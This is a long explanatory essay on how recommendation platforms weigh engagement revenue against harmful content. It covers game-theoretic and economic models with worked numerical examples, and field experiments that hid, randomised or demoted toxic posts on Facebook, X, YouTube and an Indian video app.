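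Generative AI changes these incentives by making it cheap to produce many versions of the same idea. Serra-Garcia's professional freelancers received an average of about $19 for four summaries. Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, write 360 summaries, and these affected readers in much the same way as the freelancers' summaries.

Suppose a creator earns $100 multiplied by the appeal of their most successful version, and that appeal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n versions has an expected appeal of n/(n + 1), so making one more adds:

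$100 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

At the freelancers' price, four versions are worth making, and the best has an expected appeal of 0.80. At one cent each, 99 are worth making, and the expected appeal of the best rises to 0.99. The creator doesn't need to know in advance which version is best, because the platform's ranking will reveal it. Uploaders who want to spread harmful variants can use the same method.

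Testing more versions also makes selection stricter. If the gap between engagement and value has a heavy tail, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's harmful cases, the most engaging of 99 versions may be much worse for viewers than the most engaging of four.

Cheaper production doesn't necessarily help viewers in the game of quality and tricks either. If AI halved the cost of both in Ana's original example, creators would double both, and her utility would stay at zero. More competition wouldn't help her. If tricks were free, going from two creators to ten would lower the average quality of the video she sees from 0.67 to 0.53, because each creator would have a smaller chance of winning and would usually make very little effort.

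AI-generated content can make up a much larger share of what creators upload than of what people see. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* puts uploads to TikTok at about 34 million videos a day, and many of them probably reach few people. Suppose one creator uploads 99 AI-generated versions of a video and only one is widely watched, while ten other creators each upload one handmade video that is widely watched. AI then accounts for 91% of uploads but only 9% of widely watched videos. To measure exposure, researchers would need view counts and reliable labels for AI-generated content, and they would still have to judge separately whether any of it was harmful.

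## How adversarial models represent the platform's utility

An uploader with a hundred versions of a harmful video still needs the platform to show people one of them. The platform's choice depends on what it gains and loses from each showing, so a model of this contest has to specify the platform's utility.

In an adversarial analysis, the modeller specifies players whose goals conflict, who moves first, and what each player knows and maximises. The modeller then works out what each player will do, given what it expects from the others. In the simplest version, the platform sets a ranking rule, and a hostile uploader then decides what to upload. The uploader wants as many people as possible to see harmful material, and the platform wants profit. The platform knows roughly how long people will watch a video but can only estimate whether it is harmful. The uploader knows the video is harmful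 but may have to guess how the platform will score it.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the others respond. The modeller solves it backwards, first finding the uploader's best response to each rule the platform could set, then the rule that leaves the platform best off after that response. A rule that works well on current uploads may do badly once uploaders adapt to it.

### The terms of the formula

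A fairly complete version of the platform's utility is:

U = r·T − V·D − A − C − π·F

- r·T is revenue per minute of viewing, multiplied by the minutes viewed.
- V·D is the future revenue the platform expected from each user, multiplied by the number of users who leave.
- A is the revenue it loses when advertisers leave or pay less.
- C is the cost of moderation.
- π·F is the probability of a legal penalty, multiplied by its size.

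The first term represents nearly all of an advertising company's income. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising brought in almost 97% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024.

The costs can also be substantial. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) reports that after Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, the advertising buyer GroupM classified it as a "high-risk platform" and several luxury brands paused their advertisements or left. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 statement that Facebook would spend $3.7 billion, or 5% of its revenue, on moderation.

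The formula has no term for harm. Harm affects the platform's choices only if it costs the platform money through one of the last four terms. Many models therefore replace those four terms with a single penalty, L, for each harmful view.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) sets separate targets for harmfulness, user activity and engagement instead of giving harm an explicit weight. It simulates a platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps, where the moderator has to reduce harm while keeping activity and engagement at the levels of an unmoderated platform. If the moderator can't meet all three targets, it must choose which one to miss, and that choice implicitly weighs harm against activity and engagement.

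### What one harmful view is worth

Suppose Ana's app has one free slot and earns $0.002 for each minute she watches. It could show her a harmless video, which she would watch for 4 minutes, or a harmful variant, which she would watch for 5. A harmful variant is an altered version of a harmful video that differs from the original in its appeal or in how likely the app is to detect it. The numbers in this example are invented.

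The harmless video earns the app $0.008 and the variant earns $0.010, so the app gains $0.002 by showing the variant instead. If the app could identify harmful videos with certainty, any penalty above $0.002 would make it choose the harmless one.

In practice it relies on a classifier, software that estimates the probability q that a video is harmful. The app then expects to pay q × L, and it prefers the harmless video only if:

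L > r·Δt / q

Δt is the extra viewing time. If the classifier gives the variant a 10% probability of being harmful, the penalty must exceed $0.002 ÷ 0.10 = $0.02.

Now suppose the penalty is 1 cent, five times the extra revenue, and the app has three harmful variants to choose from.

| Video | Minutes | Estimated probability of harm | Revenue | Expected penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
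| Harmless | 4 | 0% | 0.80¢ | 0 | 0.80¢ |
| Variant A | 5 | 90% | 1.00¢ | 0.90¢ | 0.10¢ |
| Variant B | 5 | 10% | 1.00¢ | 0.10¢ | 0.90¢ |
| Variant C | 4.5 | 2% | 0.90¢ | 0.02¢ | 0.88¢ |

The app ranks B first and C second, both ahead of the harmless video. Variants with high appeal and low detected risk get the most exposure, even though the penalty is more than large enough to keep the app from showing a video known to be harmful.

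If the app raised the penalty above 2 cents, B would rank behind the harmless video, and above 5 cents, C would too. But a five-minute documentary about knife crime might also get a 10% score. With a penalty of 6 cents, its net value would fall from 0.90 cents to 0.40, the same as B's, because the app can't distinguish between them.

If one in ten videos with a 10% score is harmful, and the penalty equals the damage a harmful view does, the app counts the right amount of damage on average. It counts too little when harmful videos get scores that are systematically too low. If B is certainly harmful and each view does 1 cent of damage, the app counts only a tenth of that damage. A classifier that gave B a score of 60% would lower the penalty needed from 2 cents to about a third of a cent.

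Modellers have used at least four different pictures of the platform, and each gives it a different reason to limit harmful material.

| The platform as | What it maximises | What limits harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| First mover against a hostile uploader | Engagement minus a harm penalty | The penalty and the quality of detection |
| Firm deciding how strictly to moderate | Profit from advertising or subscriptions | Users and advertisers who might leave |
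| Maximiser of posts viewed | The number of posts each user views | The user's own taste |
| Adversary of its own users | The gap between how well users could do and how well they do | The value of keeping them for later |

### A first mover against a hostile uploader

Suppose the three variants belong to one uploader, who will use whichever gets the most exposure. With a penalty of 1 cent, that is B. If the app's operator raises the penalty to 3 cents, B drops below the harmless video and the uploader switches to C. An operator who works out the uploader's response to each penalty in advance can anticipate this switch and see that excluding all three variants requires a penalty of more than 5 cents. The operator might still choose 3 cents and accept C, because the higher penalty would push too many documentaries down the rankings.

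*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the same order of moves for ordinary creators, with the platform as leader and each creator as a follower. The platform has to recommend new content before it has seen how people react to it. Creators take into account how their current uploads will affect what the platform recommends later.

A third group can sit between the two. In *Game Theory in Social Media* (2025), the platform first sets the weights on different kinds of engagement. Sponsors see the weights and set a penalty for high-drama content, which grows if a creator keeps feuding. Creators then choose between collaborating and "beefing" (quarrelling in public). The platform cares about the sponsors' penalty only because it changes what creators do and hence total engagement.

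Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, reverse the order. An auditor moves first by publishing a way to measure harmful exposure and a limit on the result, and the platform responds. If xᵥ is the share of recommendations that go to version v of some item, then:

- Platform utility is U = Σ xᵥ·u(v), where u(v) is a proxy such as watch time.
- Harmful exposure is H = Σ xᵥ·h(v), where h(v) is 1 for a harmful version and 0 for a harmless one.
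- The audit score is M = Σ xᵥ·m(v), where m(v) is the detector's score for that version.

The platform maximises its utility U while keeping harmful exposure M at or below the limit. Harm isn't subtracted from U, so the platform will allow as much of this exposure as the limit permits.

Suppose the auditor sets a limit of 0.20 for Ana's app. If the app mixed the harmless video with variant A, which scores 0.9, at most 22% of views could be harmful. If it used variant B, which scores 0.1, every view could be harmful and the app would pass with a score of 0.10. Switching from A to B would improve the app's score only because the audit measures B's harm as lower, while the share of harmful views rose from 22% to 100%.

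Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of an item the highest score that any version of it receives. All three variants would then score 0.9, and the limit would hold harmful views to 22% whichever variants the app used. In one of their invented catalogues, the same limit guaranteed that at most 23.5% of exposure was harmful, while scoring each version separately gave no useful guarantee.

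The guarantee holds whatever the platform is trying to maximise, which is an advantage because outsiders rarely know. But the auditor must correctly decide which items are versions of the same thing, and Burnat and Davidson tested the idea on synthetic data rather than on a working platform.

### A firm deciding how strictly to moderate

Economists usually ask how much harmful material a profit-seeking company would choose to allow, without modeling the hostile uploader. The answer depends on who pays the company and what effect harmful material has on those payers.

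In Liu and colleagues' model, users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user at point x gets a benefit of α·x from posting, so the most extreme users value posting most. Every user also gets a benefit v from reading, minus some annoyance for each post more extreme than their own. The platform removes all posts above a threshold y, and the users who wrote them leave. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount for each user who stays.

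Strict moderation drives away extreme users but attracts mild ones. For a threshold of at least √(2v), the mildest user who joins is at:

x(y) = −α + √(α² + y² − 2v)

When v = 0.32 and α = 0.2, an unmoderated platform keeps 57% of potential users, because everyone below 0.43 stays away. If it removes everything above 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth but attracts everyone else, so it keeps 80%. In general, an advertising platform should moderate at y = √(2v) if α is below √(2v), and otherwise leave everything up. If α were 0.9, the unmoderated platform would keep 82% of users, so removing the top fifth would cost it money.

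A subscription platform with the first set of numbers would charge each user 0.21 and remove everything above 0.46. The fee takes away part of the benefit that mild users get from reading, so the platform has to remove more to keep them. Yet Liu and colleagues find that a subscription platform is less likely to moderate at all, because a fee can instead leave it with extreme customers who don't much mind each other. They looked at the policies of 103 social media platforms and found only two that didn't moderate. Both were funded mainly by subscriptions, as predicted, but two platforms are not much evidence. Among the platforms that did moderate, those funded by advertising tended to have looser rules.

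In this model, a subscription platform always gains from better moderation technology, but an advertising platform doesn't always, because more accurate removal can shrink its user base. An advertising platform could therefore blame imperfect software for harmful posts while having little financial reason to improve it.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) assumes that harmful posts can make users stay longer, which they never do in Liu and colleagues' model. A post may make a user worse off overall yet make the next minute on the platform more attractive, perhaps because she wants to see how others respond.

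Suppose Ana's net benefit from watching for q minutes is

(4 + h)·q − q²/2 − 6h

where h is the share of harmful content. With none, she watches for 4 minutes and her benefit is 8. If everything is harmful, each minute draws her in a little more, so she watches for 5 minutes, but her benefit falls to 6.5. She stays because that is still better than nothing. An advertising company would gain 25% more viewing time. A subscription company would see the most she is willing to pay fall from 8 to 6.5, so it would prefer the harmless feed.

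Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their online appendix, an advertising platform's profit is:

profit = p(h)·a·Q − c

Here p(h) is the price of an advertisement, which can depend on h, the share of harmful content; a is the amount of advertising per unit of engagement; Q is total engagement; and c is the platform's costs. Harmful content can raise Q by keeping each user longer or reduce it by driving users away. The platform shows some harmful content if the increase in time per user is large enough.

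The advantage of subscriptions weakens when people value a platform more because others use it. Harmful content that makes a user's friends post more may make a subscription more attractive to that user, even if they dislike the content. An advertising platform can also profit by recommending some harmful posts and publicly removing others, since users may enjoy seeing it enforce the rules. Large numbers of removals are therefore weak evidence that a company has stopped profiting from the harmful posts that remain.

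These two models seem to disagree about subscriptions because they treat the source of harmful content differently. In Liu and colleagues' model, the people who post it are also customers, and the company may prefer to keep their fees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues consider only how the content affects the people who see it. Which model fits better probably depends on how many paying users want to post harmful content.

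Madio and Quinn add advertisers, who can leave too. The platform's profit is the price of an advertisement times the number of advertisers, minus the cost of moderation. Removing unsafe content protects advertisers' reputations, which Madio and Quinn call the brand-safety effect. It may also drive away users who like that content, which they call the eyeball effect. Let λ be the reputational loss to an advertiser, r the advertiser's revenue per view and φ how much users like unsafe content. In the simplest version, the platform removes nothing if:

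λ ≤ r·φ

Moderation can get either stricter or looser as brand risk (λ) rises. The following table shows the share of unsafe content that the platform removes. It uses the values behind one of Madio and Quinn's charts, in which users slightly enjoy unsafe content.

| Brand risk (λ) | Cheap moderation | Expensive moderation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 13% |
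| 0.8 | 100% | 5% |

When moderation is expensive and brand risk is very high, the platform can't afford to make advertisers feel safe. It cuts its ad prices instead, and because each advertiser is then worth less, it spends less on moderation to attract them. An advertiser boycott might therefore lead a struggling company to moderate less, though the model assumes that the platform is a monopoly and that each advertiser visits once.

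A tax on advertising revenue also reduces moderation in this model, because the platform keeps less of the revenue it earns by satisfying advertisers. But if advertisers fear unsafe content and users hardly care about it, the platform removes more of it than a planner concerned with total welfare would.

### A maximiser of posts viewed

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) models a platform that maximises only the number of posts each user views. The model has no advertisers, moderation costs or penalties. Kalra built it to explain an experiment that replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts on an Indian video platform.

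For each user, the platform first chooses q, the share of the feed that is toxic. The user then decides how many posts to view, how many to share, and what share of those will be toxic. Each user has a fixed taste for toxic posts, p, but also wants to fit in with a social group and learns the group's habits from the feed. The weight on fitting in is θ, between 0 and 1. The best choice for the user is to make toxic posts this share of what she passes on:

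s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving the toxic share of a feed would reduce the toxic share of what the user passes on by only about 10%.

The number of posts viewed has the form:

N = constant − k·θ(1 − θ)·(log(q/p))²

Here k is positive. The squared term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the platform gets the most views by matching the feed to the user's taste. For someone with a taste of 5%, a feed that is 10% toxic loses as many views as one that is 2.5% toxic. The platform therefore has no reason to show anyone more toxic content than they want, or to show less to someone who wants a great deal of it.

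This result is much more favorable to engagement ranking than Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' result. The difference comes from Kalra's assumption that a feed mismatched to the user's taste makes her uncomfortable, so she watches less. In this model, no post can both harm her and hold her attention. The model still allows for harm to other people, which is important here because many of the toxic posts on the platform attacked India's Muslim minority.

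Oddly, the toxic share has no effect on viewing if θ is 0 or 1, because the formula's second term disappears. The platform's motive to match users' tastes therefore comes entirely from a conflict between what users like and what they think their group finds acceptable to share. More plausibly, people might stop watching because the posts bore or disgust them.

Kalra also uses the result that q equals p to infer people's tastes from their behaviour before the experiment. This makes the model workable, but it also prevents the model from detecting a feed that was already showing people more toxic material than they wanted. Kalra acknowledges that real platforms also optimise likes, shares, comments and the number and price of advertisements.

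### An adversary of its own users

Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, goes furthest in treating the platform as an opponent. Hirota defines a "suppressive adversary" as one whose utility is the gap between how well other people could do and how well they actually do:

u = U(ideal) − U(actual)

Suppose two users can either cooperate, by sharing accurate information, or mislead each other. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that user gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let w be the weight each user gives to the other's payoff relative to their own. When w is below 0.25, they always mislead each other, and when it is above about 0.67, they always cooperate. Between these values, either outcome can last, because each user does what they expect the other to do. Hirota calls this range the fragile cooperation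 band.

If the adversary destroys the community's cooperation, total payoffs drop from 8 to 4 and the adversary gains 4. But it may gain more by waiting. If the gap will grow by 10% next year and the adversary values a payoff next year at 95% of one today, waiting is worth 4 × 1.10 × 0.95 = 4.18. The adversary may even benefit from keeping the community fragile, so that a collapse will be easy to cause later.

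Hirota applies this to a social media algorithm by assuming that engagement is highest when disagreement persists. Stable trust gives people little to argue about, while open hostility drives users away and attracts regulators. The most profitable state lies between the two, and the platform spends money on moderation to stay there.

The comparison explains how moderation and conflict could both serve the same company, but it assumes most of what it would need to prove about platforms' motives. A platform that earns advertising revenue doesn't benefit from its users' losses as such. If calm conversations held attention equally well, it would have no reason to prevent them, whereas a suppressive adversary still would. Hirota accepts this and writes that high engagement alone doesn't show that a platform wants to harm people. Showing that would take evidence of a company giving up revenue to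 make its users worse off, which is hard to imagine.

### Adding retention

All these models simplify what a company wants. Those that use engagement alone leave out the long-run profit a company loses when people watch more today and then delete the app.

Suppose a user of Ana's app watches 20·(1 + h) minutes a day, where h is the share of harmful content, and has a 1% × (1 + 4h²) chance of leaving for good after each day. The user's expected lifetime viewing is the daily minutes divided by the daily chance of leaving.

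| Harmful share (h) | Minutes per day | Daily chance of leaving | Lifetime minutes | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1.00% | 2,000 | $4.00 |
| 12% | 22.4 | 1.06% | 2,118 | $4.24 |
| 25% | 25 | 1.25% | 2,000 | $4.00 |
| 50% | 30 | 2.00% | 1,500 | $3.00 |
| 100% | 40 | 5.00% | 800 | $1.60 |

In this example, a company that maximised minutes per day would make the whole feed harmful, while one that maximised lifetime minutes would make about 12% of it harmful. Accounting for retention removes most of the harmful content but not all, because the first few harmful videos add viewing time and drive away almost nobody.

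A short test would not show that a harmless feed eventually produces more watch time. Over 30 days, a user with an entirely harmful feed would watch an expected 628 minutes, compared with 521 for a user with a harmless feed. The harmless feed moves ahead only after about six weeks. By day 60, its expected total is 906 minutes, compared with 763 for the harmful feed.

Retention can also change the value of a single view. If Ana is worth $4 in future revenue, an increase of 0.05 percentage points (1 in 2,000) in the chance that she leaves for good cancels the $0.002 gained from showing her the harmful variant. A company couldn't measure so small an effect for one video, so it would have to estimate the effect for a whole class of videos or ignore it.

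The retention argument works only if harmful content makes people leave. Some sensitive material seems to bring people back, so adding retention to the formula would increase how much of that material the company wants to show.

The platform's choice also depends on how many users take the harm into account. In Banchio and colleagues' model, "rational" users consider the damage when choosing a platform and "naive" users don't. Suppose a platform gets 4 minutes from each user with a harmless feed and 5 with an entirely harmful one, and that rational users will leave if more than a quarter of the feed is harmful. The platform can make a quarter of the feed harmful and keep everyone at 4.25 minutes each, or make all of it harmful and keep only the naive users at 5. If fewer than 15% of users are rational, it gets more total time from the entirely harmful feed.

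A competing platform doesn't necessarily protect users. Banchio and colleagues study a dominant platform and a smaller rival. When few users are rational, the dominant platform shows its naive users as much harmful content as it can. The rational users join the rival, which can then leave them almost as badly off as if they used no platform. Making the rival more attractive doesn't help users in this case, because the rival keeps the benefit.

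Competition can leave users worse off than monopoly when an intermediate share of users are rational and one platform is strongly dominant. A monopolist may clean up its feed to keep the rational users. A dominant platform with a rival would have to clean up much further to keep them, so it gives up on most of them and exploits its remaining users. Madio and Quinn also find that fiercer competition for users tends to loosen moderation, although their model has no naive users.

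Banchio and colleagues define harmful content as content that lowers well-being and raises engagement. Their results therefore don't apply to harmful content that people find dull or repellent.

### How large is the legal term?

Until recently, legal penalties were small enough for a large platform to ignore. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that Germany had rarely fined Facebook for failing to remove hateful content, and never more than €2 million.

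In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states. The payment is about 8.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), a larger share than the 6% maximum for the EU fine that TikTok faces. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives the total as up to $17.1 billion and adds that the District of Columbia and some US territories will also receive money.

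The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The settlement ended a federal trial in California about a week after it began, so no court ruled on whether Meta had broken the law or whether ranking by engagement is lawful. The $17 billion gives an idea of what claims about design, deception and children's data can cost, but dividing it by a number of harmful views wouldn't give a valid harm penalty.

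The formula uses the expected penalty, which is smaller than the final bill. If Meta had once thought there was a 20% chance of having to pay $17 billion, the expected penalty would have been $3.4 billion, or 1.7% of its 2025 revenue. Features that raised revenue by 2% for a single year would have more than covered that.

A penalty affects ranking only to the extent that showing more harmful content makes the penalty larger or more likely. If Meta expected to pay the same amount whether it showed a million harmful posts or a billion, the penalty would not affect its choice between them, however large it was.

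The settlement's other terms may have a more direct effect. Ortutay reports that Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily use, pauses during use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and content controls to prevent bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. For a child who would otherwise exceed the cap, a more gripping video can't increase total daily use, so the platform loses that reason to show it. The cap doesn't change the ranking for children who stop earlier or for adults.

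According to Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the deal ties Meta's child-safety reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. That condition would make sense if Meta expected young users to move to platforms that kept the features Meta was giving up.

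## What platforms lose when users see less harmful content

A harm penalty leads a self-interested platform to show less harmful content only if the penalty exceeds the revenue it would lose by doing so. Researchers have estimated that loss by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and recording how much less they use the platform. Most worked without the companies' help, using browser extensions that alter a page before the user sees it.

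### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

The most direct test comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 desktop users, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what users saw and did. For the next six weeks, without notice to any of the users, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them and hid nothing for the other 351.

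The extension hid text if software predicted that more than three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. On YouTube it hid comments but not videos, so the experiment didn't test what YouTube would lose by recommending fewer harmful videos. Across the three platforms, the extension removed 6.6% of what the treated users would otherwise have seen, and the average toxicity score of what remained was 73% lower than in the control group.

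| Daily outcome per user | Change | Standard error | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Facebook | −1.31 | 0.40 | −9% |
| Minutes on Twitter | −0.35 | 1.00 | −1% |
| Minutes on YouTube | −0.61 | 0.27 | −7% |
| Advertisements on Facebook | −2.30 | 0.43 | −27% |
| Advertisements on Twitter | −0.56 | 0.32 | −6% |
| Minutes on 38 other sites | +1.82 | 0.81 | +22% |

The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate, so Facebook probably lost between half a minute and two minutes a day per user. The Twitter estimate is much less certain and is consistent with anything from a 10% loss of time to a 7% gain.

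These numbers come from the January 2025 draft. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give no effect sizes in the abstract of their May 2026 revision, but they still report falls in time spent, content viewed and advertising impressions, along with less toxic posting and a shift to other platforms.

On Facebook, the number of advertisements fell three times as much as time spent. Facebook places advertisements between posts, roughly one for every eight posts and comments (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025, *Essays on Economics of Media*), and treated users went through 25% fewer posts in their feeds. The counts of advertisements and posts both include anything the extension hid, so hiding alone can't explain the drop. Measuring only time spent would have underestimated the effect on revenue.

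Treated users opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but the effects on likes and posts were weak and mixed in direction. This may be because people read arguments they wouldn't want others to see them endorse. A platform that judged a change by likes would therefore notice a smaller loss than one that judged it by advertisements shown.

The average toxicity of treated users' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. There was no clear change on YouTube. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, users might soon write fewer of them.

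Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues combined nine kinds of engagement into one index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.010. That standard error understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for how similar a person's behavior is from day to day. When they corrected for this, the fall on Facebook remained statistically significant, but the fall across all three platforms was significant only at the 10% level. The effect on users' own toxicity also remained significant.

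Engagement fell more among people who had seen more toxicity than the median user before the hiding began. This is awkward for a platform, because if it reduced harmful content, it would lose the most engagement among the users who see the most of it.

### Was it the toxicity?

Platforms rank posts to hold attention, so removing any 7% of a feed might make it duller. The experiment had no third group that lost the same number of harmless posts, which would have been the cleanest check. Hiding toxic text barely altered the mix of topics people saw, with small changes in only two of 26 categories. A visible glitch could also have put people off, although the extension usually hid a post on Twitter within half a second. AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* describes a follow-up on how people perceive the extension, which compares two versions of hiding with no hiding during five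 minutes on Facebook.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment without a ranked feed. They told 4,120 American adults that they were recruiting for a job transcribing social media posts, and had them practise on two. The second post was either toxic or a milder version of the same post. In one pair, the toxic post expressed hatred of Black people, and the milder one replaced only the word for them with "Mondays". In the other, an obscene insult became "You are very misguided". Participants could open a link under each post to read three comments, for no extra pay.

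About 34% opened the comments. The toxic versions raised that share by 6.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. Most of the difference came from hate, which raised the share by 9.4 points. The obscene insult raised it by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. Since the posts weren't personalized for the participants, the result can't come from disrupting a personalized feed. It supports the idea that toxicity makes people curious about how others responded.

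The participants also stated the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 more posts. If people open comments because they value toxic posts, they should ask for less after seeing one. Those who saw the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, compared with an average of about $13.60, and those who saw the obscene insult asked for almost the same as those who saw the polite version. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the practice posts less entertaining when the posts included the hateful one (24, against 35 with the Mondays version) but slightly more entertaining when they included the insult (39, against 34).

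The evidence on payment is fragile, because the 62-cent difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded pilot-study participants. The statement that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned" appears in the January 2025 abstract but not in the May 2026 one. The survey also provides little evidence about toxicity in general, because it used only two pairs of posts, and a complaint about Mondays differs from a racist statement in more than its toxicity score.

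### Replacing the ranking with chance

Kalra could run a far larger experiment because an Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users agreed to take part. For a month, the platform showed 2 million randomly chosen users a random selection of posts instead of its personalised feed, while 6 million others kept the usual ranking. Users had consented through the terms of service and did not have to volunteer, so the sample includes people who would never install a researcher's browser extension.

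Treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts (here, abusive political posts, many of them hostile to Muslims) and spent 35% less time on the platform.

Roughly half of the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed came from a less toxic feed, and the other half from users viewing fewer posts overall. Users with the normal ranking viewed an average of 247 posts in the month, of which 19, or 7.7%, were toxic. Treated users viewed about 212 posts, and a 27% fall leaves them with about 14 toxic ones, or 6.5%. The toxic share of their viewing was therefore only about 15% lower.

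Time spent fell by more than the number of posts viewed, which suggests that people skipped through the random posts faster. They may have seen the same toxic post but given it less attention, which would not show up in a count of views.

Sharing needs similar care. Suppose someone sees 100 toxic posts and passes on 10 of them. After the change she sees 73 and passes on 8. She now spreads fewer toxic posts, but the share she passes on has risen from 10% to 11%. Kalra found this pattern. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, while the probability that they shared a toxic post once they had seen it rose by 18%. (The averages alone would imply a rise of about 10%. Kalra's figure may be higher because users differ in how much they view and share.)

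The experiment reduced the spread of hateful posts by less than it reduced their visibility. Kalra concludes that users sought out material the random feed no longer gave them. Some users could also have produced this pattern without searching, since someone who likes to send friends two such posts a week can keep doing so as long as the feed still contains two. Either way, people's habits changed little, and a survey after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

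The averages combine opposite effects on different users. Among those who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment, the number of toxic posts viewed fell by 49%, from 38 a month to about 19. Among those who had seen the least, it rose from 10 to 13, because the personalised feed had shown them fewer toxic posts than random selection did. These users did not share more toxic posts, even though they saw more.

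Kalra estimates that the platform lost one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 toxic posts that an average user was spared. Since the average user saw about five fewer, the loss comes to roughly two rupees per user per month.

The 35% fall in time is a poor estimate of how much time platforms would lose by removing only toxic posts. Random selection also stopped matching people with the religious, romantic and other posts they liked, which probably explains most of the fall. In the browser experiment, which removed only toxic text, Facebook lost 9%. Kalra's result is better evidence against abolishing personalisation than against filtering hate. In Kalra's simulations, mixing diversified and customised feeds reduced the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

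### Moving hostile posts down

In a 2025 study of 1,256 American users of X, Piccardi and colleagues tested demotion, which leaves a post available to anyone who scrolls far enough. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a language model checked political posts during the summer of the 2024 election campaign for content such as support for political violence or attacks on opponents. A browser extension then reordered the For You feed so that one group saw less of this material and another saw more. Participants received $20 and knew that their feeds would change, but not whether they would see more or less of this material.

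In the ten-day experiment, people who saw less hostility felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. They also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, though The Decoder calls the reduction in engagement slight. Engagement fell in the toxicity-hiding experiment too, but ten days is a short time to judge a business cost. People who open X out of habit may take longer than that to notice that it has become calmer and decide whether they prefer it.

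A longer experiment found that changing how feeds are ranked can also increase use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, followed 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election, and changed the feeds of most of them. They tested five alternative rankings, most of which promoted or added constructive posts and news. On average, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

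Only one of the five deliberately demoted harmful material. It ranked posts higher for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower for insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. Its estimated effects, like the average, were less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. Because it promoted some posts while demoting others, its results can't show what demotion alone would do.

Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms may not face a trade-off, because their current rankings don't maximise the time users spend. This is plausible for X. Its 2023 formula heavily favoured replies, so a ranking that increased time spent but reduced replies could still have scored worse under that formula.

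The increase on X is hard to reconcile with Piccardi and colleagues' result, since both experiments ran on the same platform in the same year. The content that replaced the hostile posts may partly explain the difference. Moving a hostile post down brings up whatever X had ranked next, whereas the longer experiment usually brought up something its designers had chosen for a quality they valued. The longer experiment's duration may also matter, since users take months to adjust to a new ranking.

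Although people spent more time on X, an index of positive experiences fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, across all rankings and platforms combined. The rankings that inserted news or stereotype-challenging posts drove that fall. The ranking that demoted toxic posts showed no clear decline.

Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller network. One group's feed demoted toxic posts and accounts that post unusually often. That group saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. Enjoyment may predict whether users will stay for years better than time spent on the platform does, but a company can't sell it to advertisers.

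### When a cleaner feed makes people feel worse

A company that hides toxic posts might make up for the loss in daily use if its users become more loyal, which would be more likely if people felt better when they saw fewer of those posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found the reverse. They followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 American election campaign and some outside it. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen participants, who could otherwise use the platforms as before. All participants completed standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression.

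Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.05) in the group with filtered feeds. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose more, by 0.34 standard deviations. The worsening was still visible in a follow-up survey twelve weeks after the start.

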